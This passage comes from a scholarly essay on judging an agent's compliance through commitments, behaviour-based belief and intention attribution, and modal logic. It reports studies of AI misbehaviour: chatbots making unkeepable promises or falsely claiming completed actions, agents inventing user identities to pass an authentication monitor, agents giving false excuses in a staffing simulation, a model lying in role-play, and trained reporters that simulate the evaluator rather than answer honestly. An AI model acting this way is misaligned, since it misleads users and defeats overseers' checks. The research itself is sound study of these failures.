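The record doesn't stop Ben from stalling, though, since the commitment still expires if he keeps a student there for three hours. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) points out that a conditional commitment doesn't impose an order in time either. Ben could discharge the commitment early by locking the door with the students still inside. To prevent this, Ann would have to write the order into the commitment.

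The observer also needs evidence of each event. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a commitment counts as violated only once someone has verified the failure, so a lack of evidence that Ben did the job isn't enough. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) has the parties specify the required evidence and a remedy in advance.

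Lost messages are a problem for commitments too. If Ben's "I will" never reaches Ann, his record contains a commitment that hers lacks. An observer who saw only one side's messages would agree with that side about whether Ben had committed.

### Which grades the record can establish

Suppose Ben has promised Ann that the door will be locked by six. Here are the results for the earlier stories, then for a new one in which he never replies to her.

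| What happens | Grade | Commitment at six |
|---|---|---|
| The night porter locks the door first | 1 | discharged |
| Ben's sleeve catches on the key and turns it | 2 | discharged |
| Ben turns the key to get his coat | 3 | discharged |
| Ben forgets his promise and locks up out of habit | 4 | discharged |
| Ben locks the door because Ann asked | 5 | discharged |
| Ben tries to lock the door, but the bolt slips | none | violated |
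| Ben never replies, but locks the door because Ann asked | 5 | none |

Discharging the commitment establishes only grade 1, because Ben promised only that the door would be locked. If he had promised to lock it *himself*, the porter could not discharge the commitment for him, and a record that Ben turned the key would establish grade 2. Grade 3 also requires assuming that he turned it on purpose.

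Even if Ben reworded his promise to say that he would lock the door *because Ann asked*, nobody could verify that he had discharged that commitment. The record contains her request, his agreement and the act, in that order, and his "I will" is good evidence that he heard her. But the order would be the same whether he locked the door because of her request or out of habit.

The last two rows count against using commitments as the only test. In one, Ben violates his commitment despite an honest attempt, and in the other he complies in the fullest sense but has no commitment to discharge. The record of commitments is a better guide to whether Ann has a legitimate complaint than to whether Ben was willing.

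### Whether commitments depend on attitudes

Longin and Nguyen would say that this analysis should start with the agent's internal states, since they regard commitments as public expressions of those states. In the theory of speech acts they use, someone who promises to do something expresses an intention to do it, and the promise is defective if he has no such intention.

Singh would probably answer with the auction example. The bidder who raised a hand by mistake expressed no internal state but still owes the money. Longin and Nguyen could reply that an insincere promise does express an intention, though not one the speaker has. But they would then be conceding most of what Singh needs, because what Ben owes Ann would depend on what he expressed, regardless of what he intended.

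Their argument is stronger when it isn't clear whether anyone has promised anything. Suppose Ann says "the door needs locking" and Ben nods on his way past. Was he agreeing, or just saying hello? Singh accepts that answering this sort of question means inferring what the speaker had in mind. His languages avoid the problem by labelling each message as a request, a promise and so on, but Ben's nod has no label.

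### Commitments as a stand-in for intentions

Some researchers keep intention in their theory and use commitments as evidence for it. In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) consider an autonomous delivery vehicle. It may be nearby with a full battery and still not deliver your groceries because it has committed to another delivery. They therefore want to know what the vehicle intends. They argue that full access to an agent's intentions would violate privacy and good software design, so they use the commitments it has publicly announced.

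Event-B is a method for building a model in stages and proving properties at each stage. A model has *events*, which change its variables, and each event has *guards*, which are conditions that must be true before it can happen. In this model, the event *trust* adds an entry to a list of who trusts whom with which task. The first version requires that the trusted agents are able to do the task. The second adds that the truster knows about their abilities, and the third adds the guard

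$$commitments[\{i\mapsto(j\mapsto t)\}]=\{\mathrm{TRUE}\},$$

which means that the agents $j$ have committed to doing task $t$ for $i$.

A tool called Rodin automatically proved that the event in the first version preserves two properties: no agent trusts itself, and for every truster and task there is always a group that can do the task. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah report that the proofs for the later versions fail without the extra guards.

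As printed, however, the new guard is circular, because the variable *commitments* has values only for entries already on the trust list, so no new entry can ever pass. Defining *commitments* for every combination of agents and task would fix this.

They describe the variable as recording both whether an agent is committed and whether it intends to do the task. But an agent can be committed without intending to do the task, as when Ben says "I will" only to get rid of Ann. The variable is still TRUE, he passes the guard, and until six o'clock his record is the same as if he had meant it. Every proof still holds, because the proofs are about how the list changes, not whether anyone does the work.

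After six, the observer can tell that he broke his promise if the door is open. But if he happened to lock it because of his coat, the observer doesn't have even that evidence. So an insincere promise mostly takes away the observer's ability to predict. Ann still has grounds to complain if he lets her down, but she can no longer treat his word as a sign of what he will do.

### Checking AI agents without attributing beliefs

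One of Singh's three claims, that Ben can do what he promises, is often easy to check when Ben is a program. A chatbot that runs only when its user writes can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow". *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests for such promises by comparing what a model says with the tools it has and when it runs.

In one test, models received 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made a promise they couldn't keep, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which also judged the answers, including its own, failed in 4.4%. A scheduling tool reduced the smaller models' failures to 14.8%, but they sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool.

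This approach requires deciding which sentences are promises, as with Ben's nod, but not what a model believed. Tang and colleagues used a language model to identify promises, and it found a commitment in 69% of the responses where human annotators found one. Two annotators working separately agreed almost perfectly on how to classify the responses. People can apparently recognise most promises of this kind from the text alone, which helps Singh's case.

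Other checks are based only on an agent's actions, not its promises. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define a safety property as a temporal-logic formula about the sequence of an agent's actions and the states it passes through. For example, an agent must authenticate a user before reading any data. A system called Agent-C enforces such rules while the model chooses its next action. It raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and slightly increased the share of tasks the model completed.

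Such checks are reliable only if the formula captures what the request meant. On one benchmark that asked models to translate planning tasks from English into a formal language, GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning 24.8% of the time, and those of the best specially trained model 34.2%. These are old models, but the verdict still depends on how the observer writes the request as a formula, as it did with Ann's "lock the door".

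An agent can also follow the rules without doing what the principal asked. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identities to get past the authentication check. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very low certainty for seven of their nine main claims, including this one, which rests on a single study.

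They also warn that checking agents one at a time misses problems that arise between them, such as collusion. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) place a program between negotiating language-model agents to test each message against fixed rules before delivering it. For example, turn numbers must go up by one, and nobody may change the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the program sends it back to its sender. If a message is allowed but odd, such as an offer worse for its sender than the last one, the program delivers it with a flag.

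In one task, two agents divided two goods that they valued differently. An even split would give them 75% of the best possible joint value. Each row below covers 30 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement.

| Model | Rules checked? | Average share of best value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | no | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
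| Llama 4 Scout | yes | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Checking made the smaller model's results more consistent. The change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be chance.

The other task was an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. With both models, the item went to the right bidder in all 30 auctions. But the winning bid was truthful in all 30 for Llama 4 Scout and in only one for Llama 3.1 8B. Truthful and untruthful bids are equally valid under the rules. Albayaydh and Zhao could tell them apart only because they had written each bidder's private valuation into its instructions.

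## How an observer attributes beliefs and intentions from behaviour

Nobody has written down what Ben values, so an observer who wants to know why he turned the key has to infer it from his behaviour. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1995), in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, treat this as a search for a combination of beliefs, preferences and a rule for making decisions under uncertainty that would make the observed behaviour the agent's best choice. They describe the agent as if it had these, so it could be machine code that contains nothing resembling a belief.

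### Searching for beliefs that fit

The method starts with the worlds that the agent can't rule out, given its information. The agent's beliefs are the worlds among these that it considers plausible. The observer lists how good the result of each available plan would be in each believed world, and the agent's decision rule ranks the plans by comparing these lists. For example, the *maximin* rule ranks plans by their worst result, while the *principle of indifference* ranks them by their average result. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent always follows a plan its rule ranks highest, which they call the agency hypothesis.

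In their example, a robot is looking for a can that is at A, B or C. It can recognise the can from two metres away, and its utility is 30 minus the number of metres it travels. If it believes the can is at A or B, it might plan to try A first (11 metres away) and then B (4 metres further), for a utility of 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. The observer sees the robot set off along a path to the left of the middle. If the robot believed the can was at A, it would head straight there, and if it believed the can could be at any of the three places, it would do better to go up the middle. Its path therefore fits the belief that the can is at A or B. The observer can then predict that the robot will keep going until it can see which of those two places has the can.

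This inference works only because the observer knows the robot's utility and assumes a decision rule. Suppose the observer knows that a locked door gives Ben 10 units of utility and that turning the key takes away 1.

| | The lock works | The lock is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the key | 9 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If Ben uses maximin, he turns the key only if he is sure that the lock works, since otherwise his worst case is −1 and he would do better to stay in his chair. If he uses the principle of indifference, he turns it even if he has no idea whether the lock works, because the average outcome is 4. An observer who sees him turn the key can therefore conclude that he is sure the lock works if he uses maximin, but only that he hasn't ruled it out if he uses the principle of indifference.

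The second Ben's behaviour fits two sets of beliefs, "it works" and "it works or it's jammed". Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm selects the *most general* beliefs, the largest set of worlds that still explains the behaviour. This attributes as few convictions as possible to the agent, so the observer would say that Ben has no opinion about the lock.

To predict what Ben does next, the observer also needs to know how his beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that when an agent learns something, it keeps every world it took seriously except those the new information rules out. If none are left, it may start again with any beliefs that fit the information. They prove that this assumption is not very restrictive, at least for agents that forget nothing and satisfy a mild consistency condition. If some beliefs explain such an agent's behaviour at the start and each time it has to start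 again, then beliefs that change in this way explain all its behaviour.

### When an attribution exists and when it is unique

Some behaviour doesn't fit any attribution of this kind. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, describe a class of "goal-seeking" agents whose behaviour does. They also suggest criteria for choosing among the models that fit an agent, and give conditions under which only one model remains.

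*On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives exact conditions for maximin, stated in terms of what the agent would prefer to do in every possible state of information. The main one is that if the agent prefers an action when it knows the world is in one set of states, and also when it knows the world is in another, it must prefer that action when it knows only that the world is in one or the other. Ben violates this if he would lock up on learning that Ann is in the building, and also on learning that she has gone home, but would not lock up when he doesn't know which. The second condition rules out certain circular preferences.

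The first condition also explains why a cautious agent's most general beliefs are unique, once its preferences are fixed. If turning the key has the best worst case for one set of worlds and also for another, it has the best worst case for the two sets combined. The observer can therefore merge all the sets that fit the agent's behaviour, and the result is the largest set that fits.

The decision rule is harder to pin down. In the following table, which Brafman and Tennenholtz use to compare four rules, each rule selects a different action:

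| Action | World 1 | World 2 | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | Minmax regret: keep the largest possible shortfall from the best action small |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | Competitive ratio: the same, with the shortfall measured as a ratio |
| 3 | 30 | 21 | Maximin: get the best worst case |
| 4 | 70 | 1 | Maximax: get the best best case |

An observer who knew these utilities could identify the rule from the choice. But Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that any pattern of preferences that fits one of the first three rules also fits the other two, with different utilities. So if the observer doesn't know what Ben values, they can't tell which of the three rules he uses, even from a complete record of what he would do in every state of information.

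### Two explanations for one turn of the key

Suppose the observer doesn't know Ben's preferences either. In attribution A, Ben thinks the lock works and assigns a value of 10 to a locked door. In attribution B, he thinks the lock is jammed and assigns a value of 2 to being seen to try. In both, turning the key itself has a value of −1 and doing nothing has a value of 0. Ben's net gain from turning the key is 9 under A and 1 under B, so he turns it in both cases. He intends to lock the door only under A, which matters for grade 4.

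A trial with nobody watching distinguishes attribution A from B. Under A, Ben still expects to gain 9 by turning the key, but under B he now expects to lose 1, so he leaves it alone. The table shows his expected gain from turning the key, and adds a third attribution, C, and a second trial.

| Attribution | Watched | Nobody watching | Watched, after Ann tells him the lock is jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
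| A: thinks the lock works, values a locked door at 10 | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| B: thinks the lock is jammed, values being seen to try at 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C: thinks the lock works, values being seen to try at 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Neither trial separates B from C, because if Ben wants only to be seen trying, he has no reason to care about the lock. If he leaves the key alone when nobody is watching, the observer learns something about what he wants but nothing about what he believes. To find out what he believes, Ann could offer him a prize worth 5 for correctly saying whether the door will be locked once he has turned the key. He would say no under B and yes under C.

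The results of the trials also depend on what else Ben believes. If he suspects a hidden camera, then under B he still expects to gain by turning the key, and the observer will wrongly infer A. If he doesn't believe Ann about the jammed lock, then under A he turns the key anyway, and the observer will wrongly infer B.

### Inferring goals from plans and models

Other methods of attribution start from plans or from a probabilistic model. In plan recognition, the observer has a library of the agent's possible plans, like the one in a Gwendolen program, and looks for plans whose steps match the behaviour so far. For example, walking to the door and taking the key off its hook fits both "lock up" and "fetch the coat", so the observer has to wait for a step that belongs to only one of them.

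A model-based method assigns each action a probability given the agent's beliefs and goals, then uses Bayes' rule to infer those beliefs and goals from the actions observed. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which an agent usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes makes mistakes, and larger mistakes are exponentially rarer. The probability that Ben chooses an option is therefore proportional to $e^{\text{gain}}$.

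Suppose the observer initially considers A and B equally likely. Under A, the probability that Ben turns the key when watched is $e^9/(e^9+1)$, or nearly 1. Under B it is $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. Seeing him turn it therefore raises the probability of A only to 58%. If he also turns it when nobody is watching, the probability of A rises to 84%, and if he doesn't, it falls to about 0.02%. The unwatched trial is much better at ruling out A than at confirming it, because a Ben who wants only to be seen trying might turn the key by mistake and lose 1, but a Ben who wants the door locked would hardly ever lose 9 by failing to turn it.

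These percentages depend on the scale of the utilities. If every utility were ten times larger, turning the key unobserved would make A almost certain. Choosing the scale means assuming how often Ben makes mistakes, and the observer has no independent evidence about that.

Limited memory and computing power also constrain belief attribution. In *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, Alechina and Logan (2010) study agents that attribute beliefs to one another under these constraints. They show that the attributions are not guaranteed to be correct, even in the limit.

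### Why behaviour and simplicity don't settle preferences

All these methods assume that Ben tends to choose what he thinks is best. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They represent an agent as a *reward function*, which specifies what it wants, and a *planning algorithm*, which turns wants into behaviour. They prove that behaviour alone can't determine how to divide an agent into these two parts, and that the same behaviour always also fits an agent with exactly the opposite preferences.

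Here is how that looks for Ben when he behaves as in attribution A:

| What Ben wants | How he chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door is worth 10 and turning the key costs 1 | He takes the option with the highest total | He picks 9 over 0 |
| A locked door is worth −10 and turning the key is worth 1 | He takes the option with the lowest total | He picks −9 over 0 |
| Nothing | A fixed rule makes him turn the key whenever the first Ben would | He turns the key |

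No trial can distinguish these three. Whatever the observer changes, the second Ben's totals are the first Ben's with the sign reversed, and the second Ben always picks his lowest total.

The second Ben is strange, but his description is hardly more complicated than the first one's, since it just swaps "highest" for "lowest" and reverses the signs. Mindermann and Armstrong's second result is that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations can't separate the true division from others that lead to high *regret*. Roughly, someone who used one of these other divisions to try to give the agent what it wants could serve the agent very badly.

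Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs simple "normative" assumptions about what counts as rational or as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these. Brafman and Tennenholtz's agency hypothesis is one such assumption. Mindermann and Armstrong don't suggest that people actually are anti-rational.

Another reply is that the choice doesn't matter, because all three Bens will do the same things. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the two authors, accepts this for scientific theories. If two theories make the same predictions about all possible data, it makes no practical difference which we use. But people use preferences for more than prediction. If Ann wants to do Ben a favour by locking his office, she needs to know whether he likes locked doors.

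A more radical reply is that there isn't always a fact about which attribution is correct. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt a version of this view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. They accept that several attributions may predict equally well. For example, if you tell a colleague that you left your keycard at home, there may be no precise answer to whether you believe it's on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface.

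This seems right about the keycard but harder to accept about whether Ben likes or hates locked doors. The observer would do better to assume that Ben chooses what he thinks is best, and to list that assumption among the premises of the proof, since none of the trials could have supported it.

### Intention as a causal test

Ward and colleagues (2024) build the assumption of rationality into their definition of intention, which asks whether an alternative would have been just as good if it had also guaranteed the outcome. Their formal version uses a causal model of the situation as the agent sees it. The agent follows a policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat\pi$ instead. It intends the outcomes $Y$ in the circumstances $W$ if

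$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

and no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ would do. The left side is the total utility the agent expects from $\pi$. The right side is what it would expect from $\hat\pi$ if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ came out as they would under $\pi$.

Under attribution A, Ben expects 9 from turning the key. He would get 10 by doing nothing if the door were going to be locked anyway, so he intends to lock it. Under B, he expects 1 from turning the key. He would get 2 by doing nothing if people were going to see him as having tried anyway, so he intends to be seen as having tried. He can't intend to lock the door under B, because he thinks it's jammed, and Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome it believes it can't affect.

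The definition gives an odd result when Ben isn't sure what else will happen. Suppose that on some evenings, unknown to him, the porter would lock the door later if Ben didn't. On those evenings the door ends up locked whatever Ben does, so by this definition he doesn't intentionally cause it to be locked by the end of the evening. Yet he thinks and acts just as he does on any other evening. The difference-making test for "because" had a similar problem when Cara was about to ask him too.

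Since observers usually can't see an agent's causal model, Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural* intention. The observer arranges for the outcome to happen anyway and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If Ben would otherwise have locked the door, but stays in his chair because he knows Ann has had the porter lock it, then he had intended to lock it. Ann doesn't need to know what Ben values to run this test.

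They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it finds the best policy however the observer changes the situation, and if it changes its policy only for a strict gain. If Ben locks up out of habit, he doesn't meet these conditions. He might walk to the door and turn the key even though he knows the porter is coming, and under the behavioural test he would then count as never having intended to lock it.

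One of their examples is a program that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The program was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. A second program, trained with coins in varied places, changed course to collect the coin and passed the test.

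The test result was harder to interpret for GPT-4, a language model from 2023. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it changed its behaviour once he already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user had the knowledge. Similarly, if Ann tells Ben that the porter will lock up, he may stay in his chair because he thinks she is withdrawing her request.

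They acknowledge that the test assumes the observer and the agent share a causal model, and that it is unclear how far language models are robustly optimal. Checking every combination of outcomes that an agent might have had in mind also isn't feasible.

### Asking the agent what it believes

Ann's prize for a correct answer works because someone can check the door. A Ben who tells the truth about things nobody can check would be more useful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can produce such an agent. It calls an answer *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable, so an honest answer can still be false.

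Suppose Ben is a program with a sensor on the bolt, and Ann is training him to report whether the door is locked. She can't see the door, so she rewards him when his answer matches a lamp on her desk. Two quite different programs would get full marks. One reports what it believes about the door, and the other reports what Ann will conclude from the lamp. Friedl and colleagues call the second an *evaluation simulator*. They prove two theorems about such cases:

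- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, the lamp might stick in cold weather. Here "robustly capable" means that the agent does as well as possible by the training reward in every situation.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, then training *may* produce the simulator. This assumes that the training method is indifferent between all agents that do equally well in training.

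The second, the impossibility result, shows only that such a method can't guarantee an honest agent, not that training can't produce one. Friedl and colleagues' abstract states this more strongly, as a result about any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour. But a method could depend only on behaviour and still not be indifferent between honest and dishonest programs. If honest programs happened to be easier to learn, for instance, training would favour them. A method that inspected the program's internal workings might also favour the honest one.

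The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. The questions can only be about the value of a variable, such as whether the door is locked. Friedl and colleagues leave questions about causal structure, such as "Did you turn the key because Ann asked?", for later work.

They also prove that, in suitable environments, honest answers and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding true answers then rewards honesty, as long as someone can recognise the true answers.

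### Attributing beliefs to language models

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps an observer work out the third. With animals, the observer can usually guess the desires, such as for food or safety, and infer beliefs from what the animal does. With a language model, the observer may not know what it wants, if it wants anything, and so has to guess both its desires and its beliefs from its actions.

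A language model's beliefs also change much more easily with context. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. In scenarios from MASK, a test of honesty, by contrast, a single message saying that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

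In one of these scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asked it about a security breach. The model lied, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it very often answered that the author was an AI researcher. It may therefore not have intended to deceive anyone. These models are from 2025, and Smith and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally considered the MASK scenarios less realistic.

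Beliefs are also hard to attribute to a model in a conversation because it only talks. People often catch a liar because his actions contradict his words, but if a chatbot says two contradictory things, an observer can't easily tell which one it believes. Models that use tools provide better evidence, since their actions can contradict their words.

Even then, the behaviour may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. The observer can similarly test a model by changing what it has reason to believe and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. But the model may treat the change as an instruction to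 play along.

Some researchers avoid the problem by attributing less. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had AI agents assign staff to projects in a simulated company. Two employees had said in private messages that they wouldn't work with one colleague, and other agents pressed for reasons. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from that colleague, and 107 of these gave false or misleading reasons. For example, an agent might claim that its employee was well suited to the other project, although she had written in her messages that she was unprepared for it.

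Taraz and colleagues count a claim as false if it contradicts the agent's own information and the agent uses it to get its way or to deflect the question. They leave intention out of their labels because a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect why it acted. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that evidence contradicted what they were about to say, yet still concluded that the claim wasn't false. An observer who trusted that reasoning might decide that the agents believed their own excuses.

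### Which beliefs people choose to attribute

People attribute beliefs to each other all the time without doing any of these calculations. Ying and colleagues studied how they choose which beliefs to mention. They showed 41 people animations of a player looking for keys hidden in boxes, and asked them to rank three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. They then compared the average rankings with those from a model that scored each statement in three ways:

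- **Accuracy** is how probable the statement is, given what the player did.
- **Informativity** is how much the statement would tell a listener who could see the boxes but had drawn no conclusions from the player's actions.
- **Causal relevance** is, roughly, whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and would have acted as observed with it.

| Factors in the model | Correlation with people's rankings |
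|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

When the player walks to box 1, people would rather say "she thinks there's a blue key in box 1" than "she believes box 2 is empty", even if she has just looked in box 2. The second statement is almost certainly true, but it doesn't explain where she is going.

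People may still care whether an attribution is true, despite the low figure for accuracy. Ying and colleagues expected people to reject obviously false statements, so they used only plausible ones, which left accuracy less room to make a difference. The result is still a reason to be cautious about what witnesses say. A witness who saw Ben at the door and reports that "he thought Ann had asked him to" may have chosen that belief because it would explain why he turned the key, without any other evidence that he heard her.

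## How the verdict changes with the attitudes attributed

Several attributions usually fit one trace, so the observer often can't tell which is correct. The observer can still find out which verdicts depend on the attribution by holding the trace fixed, changing only the beliefs and goals attributed to Ben, and checking whether his grade changes.

Suppose Ann said "lock the door" near Ben, he turned the key, and the door locked. An attribution has to fit this trace and the observer's assumptions, which include the axioms of the logic. A verdict can then be robust, contingent or refuted:

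| Verdict | True under … | From the trace and assumptions, the observer can prove … |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | every attribution that fits | the verdict |
| Contingent | some attributions that fit, but not all | neither the verdict nor its negation |
| Refuted | no attribution that fits | its negation |

The last column depends on the soundness and completeness of Longin and Nguyen's axioms. Let $T$ be the trace and $\Gamma$ the observer's assumptions about this case, and treat each attribution as a model with a world where $T$ and $\Gamma$ are both true. If the verdict $\varphi$ is true under every attribution, then $(T\wedge\Gamma)\to\varphi$ is true at every world of every model, so by completeness it has a proof. If $\varphi$ is false under at least one attribution, that model is a countermodel, so by soundness there is no proof.

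One model where a verdict is true and one where it is false are therefore enough to show that it is contingent. Showing that a verdict is robust requires a proof, because no list of examples covers every model.

The observer should first check that at least one attribution fits the trace. If the trace contradicts the observer's assumptions, no attribution fits, and every verdict is then both robust and refuted. This would happen if the observer assumed that Ben had no key and then saw him turn one.

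### A countermodel in full

The verdict that Ben reached grade 4, meaning that he turned the key so that the door would be locked, is not robust. The coat story shows this with a case in which Ben is wrong about the door. In the following countermodel, he is right about the door but wrongly thinks the lock is jammed, and he turns the key only so that Ann will see him try.

In the table, $w$ is the actual world and $v$ is the only world that fits Ben's beliefs and choices before he acts. The worlds $w^+$ and $v^+$ come next.

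| | $w$ (actual) | $v$ | $w^+$ | $v^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True atoms | *asked* | *asked*, *jammed* | *asked*, *locked* | *asked*, *jammed* |
| What Ben is about to do | turn the key | turn the key | wait | wait |
| Next world | $w^+$ | $v^+$ | $w^+$ | $v^+$ |
| Worlds that fit his beliefs | $v$ | $v$ | $v^+$ | $v^+$ |
| Worlds that fit his choices | $v$ | $v$ | $v^+$ | $v^+$ |

Let each action be able to lead only to the next world shown, and let Ann's arrows and the obligation arrows run from each world to itself. The model then meets all of Longin and Nguyen's constraints:

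| Constraint | Why it holds for Ben |
|---|---|
| Belief arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean | From $w$ and $v$ they all end at $v$, and from $w^+$ and $v^+$ they all end at $v^+$ |
| No world has two next worlds, and the next world is one the action could lead to | Read off the table |
| Somebody acts in every world | Ben waits in $w^+$ and $v^+$, which would otherwise break this rule |
| He does what he chooses and is able to do (IntAct1), and chooses what he does (IntAct2) | In every world he does the same thing as in the world that fits his choices there |
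| Some world fits both his beliefs and his choices (weak realism) | The same world fits both |
| He is right about his own choices | The worlds that fit his choices are the same at $w$ as at $v$, and the same at $w^+$ as at $v^+$ |

At $w$, Ben is about to turn the key and the door will be locked afterwards, so $\mathsf{Do}\,locked$ is true. He also turns the key in $v$, so $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ is true and he reaches grade 3. But in $v$ the door stays unlocked, so $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,locked$ is false and he fails grade 4.

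In this model, $v$ is the only world that fits Ben's choices, so he has chosen that the door *stay unlocked*, but in the story he doesn't care. We can fix this by letting $w$ fit his choices too, at both $w$ and $v$. The door gets locked in only one of the two worlds, so he has chosen neither result. The constraints still hold, and he still fails grade 4.

If the observer could establish that Ben thought the key wouldn't lock the door, that would refute grade 4, because under weak realism Ben can't choose a result that he believes won't happen.

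### Five grades and four attributions

Here are four attributions that fit the trace:

- **Sincere.** Ben heard Ann, thought the lock worked, and turned the key to lock the door because she had asked.
- **Pretending.** He heard her, thought the lock was jammed, and turned the key to be seen trying.
- **Unaware.** He was wearing headphones and didn't hear her, but locked the door to protect the equipment.
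- **Habit.** He heard her, but locked up at six as he always does.

| Grade | Sincere | Pretending | Unaware | Habit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the door is locked | yes | yes | yes | yes | robust |
| 2: Ben did the act that locked it | yes | yes | yes | yes | robust |
| 3: he chose the act | yes | yes | yes | yes | robust |
| 4: he chose it so that the door would be locked | yes | no | yes | yes | contingent |
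| 5: he did so because he believed Ann had asked | yes | no | no | no | contingent |

The trace contains grades 1 and 2, so no attribution that fits the trace can change them. Grade 3 is robust because it follows from the trace by IntAct2, and four cases of "yes" in a row would not have been enough to show that it is robust.

The pretender fails grade 5 only because the grades are cumulative. He did act because of Ann's request, since he wouldn't have touched the key without it, but he acted to put on a show. The unaware Ben knows nothing of the request, yet he does better on grade 4. If Ann wants the door locked, he shares her aim, while the pretender only wants her approval.

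The "yes" for habit at grade 4 applies only if Ben still turns the key in order to lock up. If the habit has become just a hand movement, he may have chosen to turn the key without choosing any result, and the entry should be "no".

Since the logic can't express "because", no formula separates the habitual Ben from the sincere one. The observer can show that grade 5 is contingent by pointing to the unaware Ben, who lacks the belief that Ann asked. But if a recording proved that Ben heard her, the observer couldn't use the formulas to determine whether he was habitual or sincere.

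### When an axiom replaces evidence

The robust verdict on grade 3 depends on IntAct2. Without that axiom, we can model a case where Ben only means to walk past the door, but his sleeve catches on the key and turns it. At $w$ he is about to walk past and turn the key, and both actions lead to $w^+$, where the door is locked. In $v$, the only world that fits his beliefs and choices, he walks past without touching the key and the door stays unlocked. In the two later worlds he just keeps walking.

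This model meets all the remaining constraints. IntAct1 holds because he walks past, as he chose to. $\mathsf{Do}\,locked$ is true at $w$, but $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ is false for turning the key. Grade 3 is now contingent, although the observer has seen the same things as before.

Courts decide this case by case. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'*, quotes the American Model Penal Code's list of involuntary acts, for which nobody is liable: reflexes and convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, conduct under hypnosis, and any other bodily movement that doesn't come from the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". IntAct2 assumes that nothing on this list ever happens. Habitual movements count as voluntary under this wording, which also supports the "yes" for habit at grade 3.

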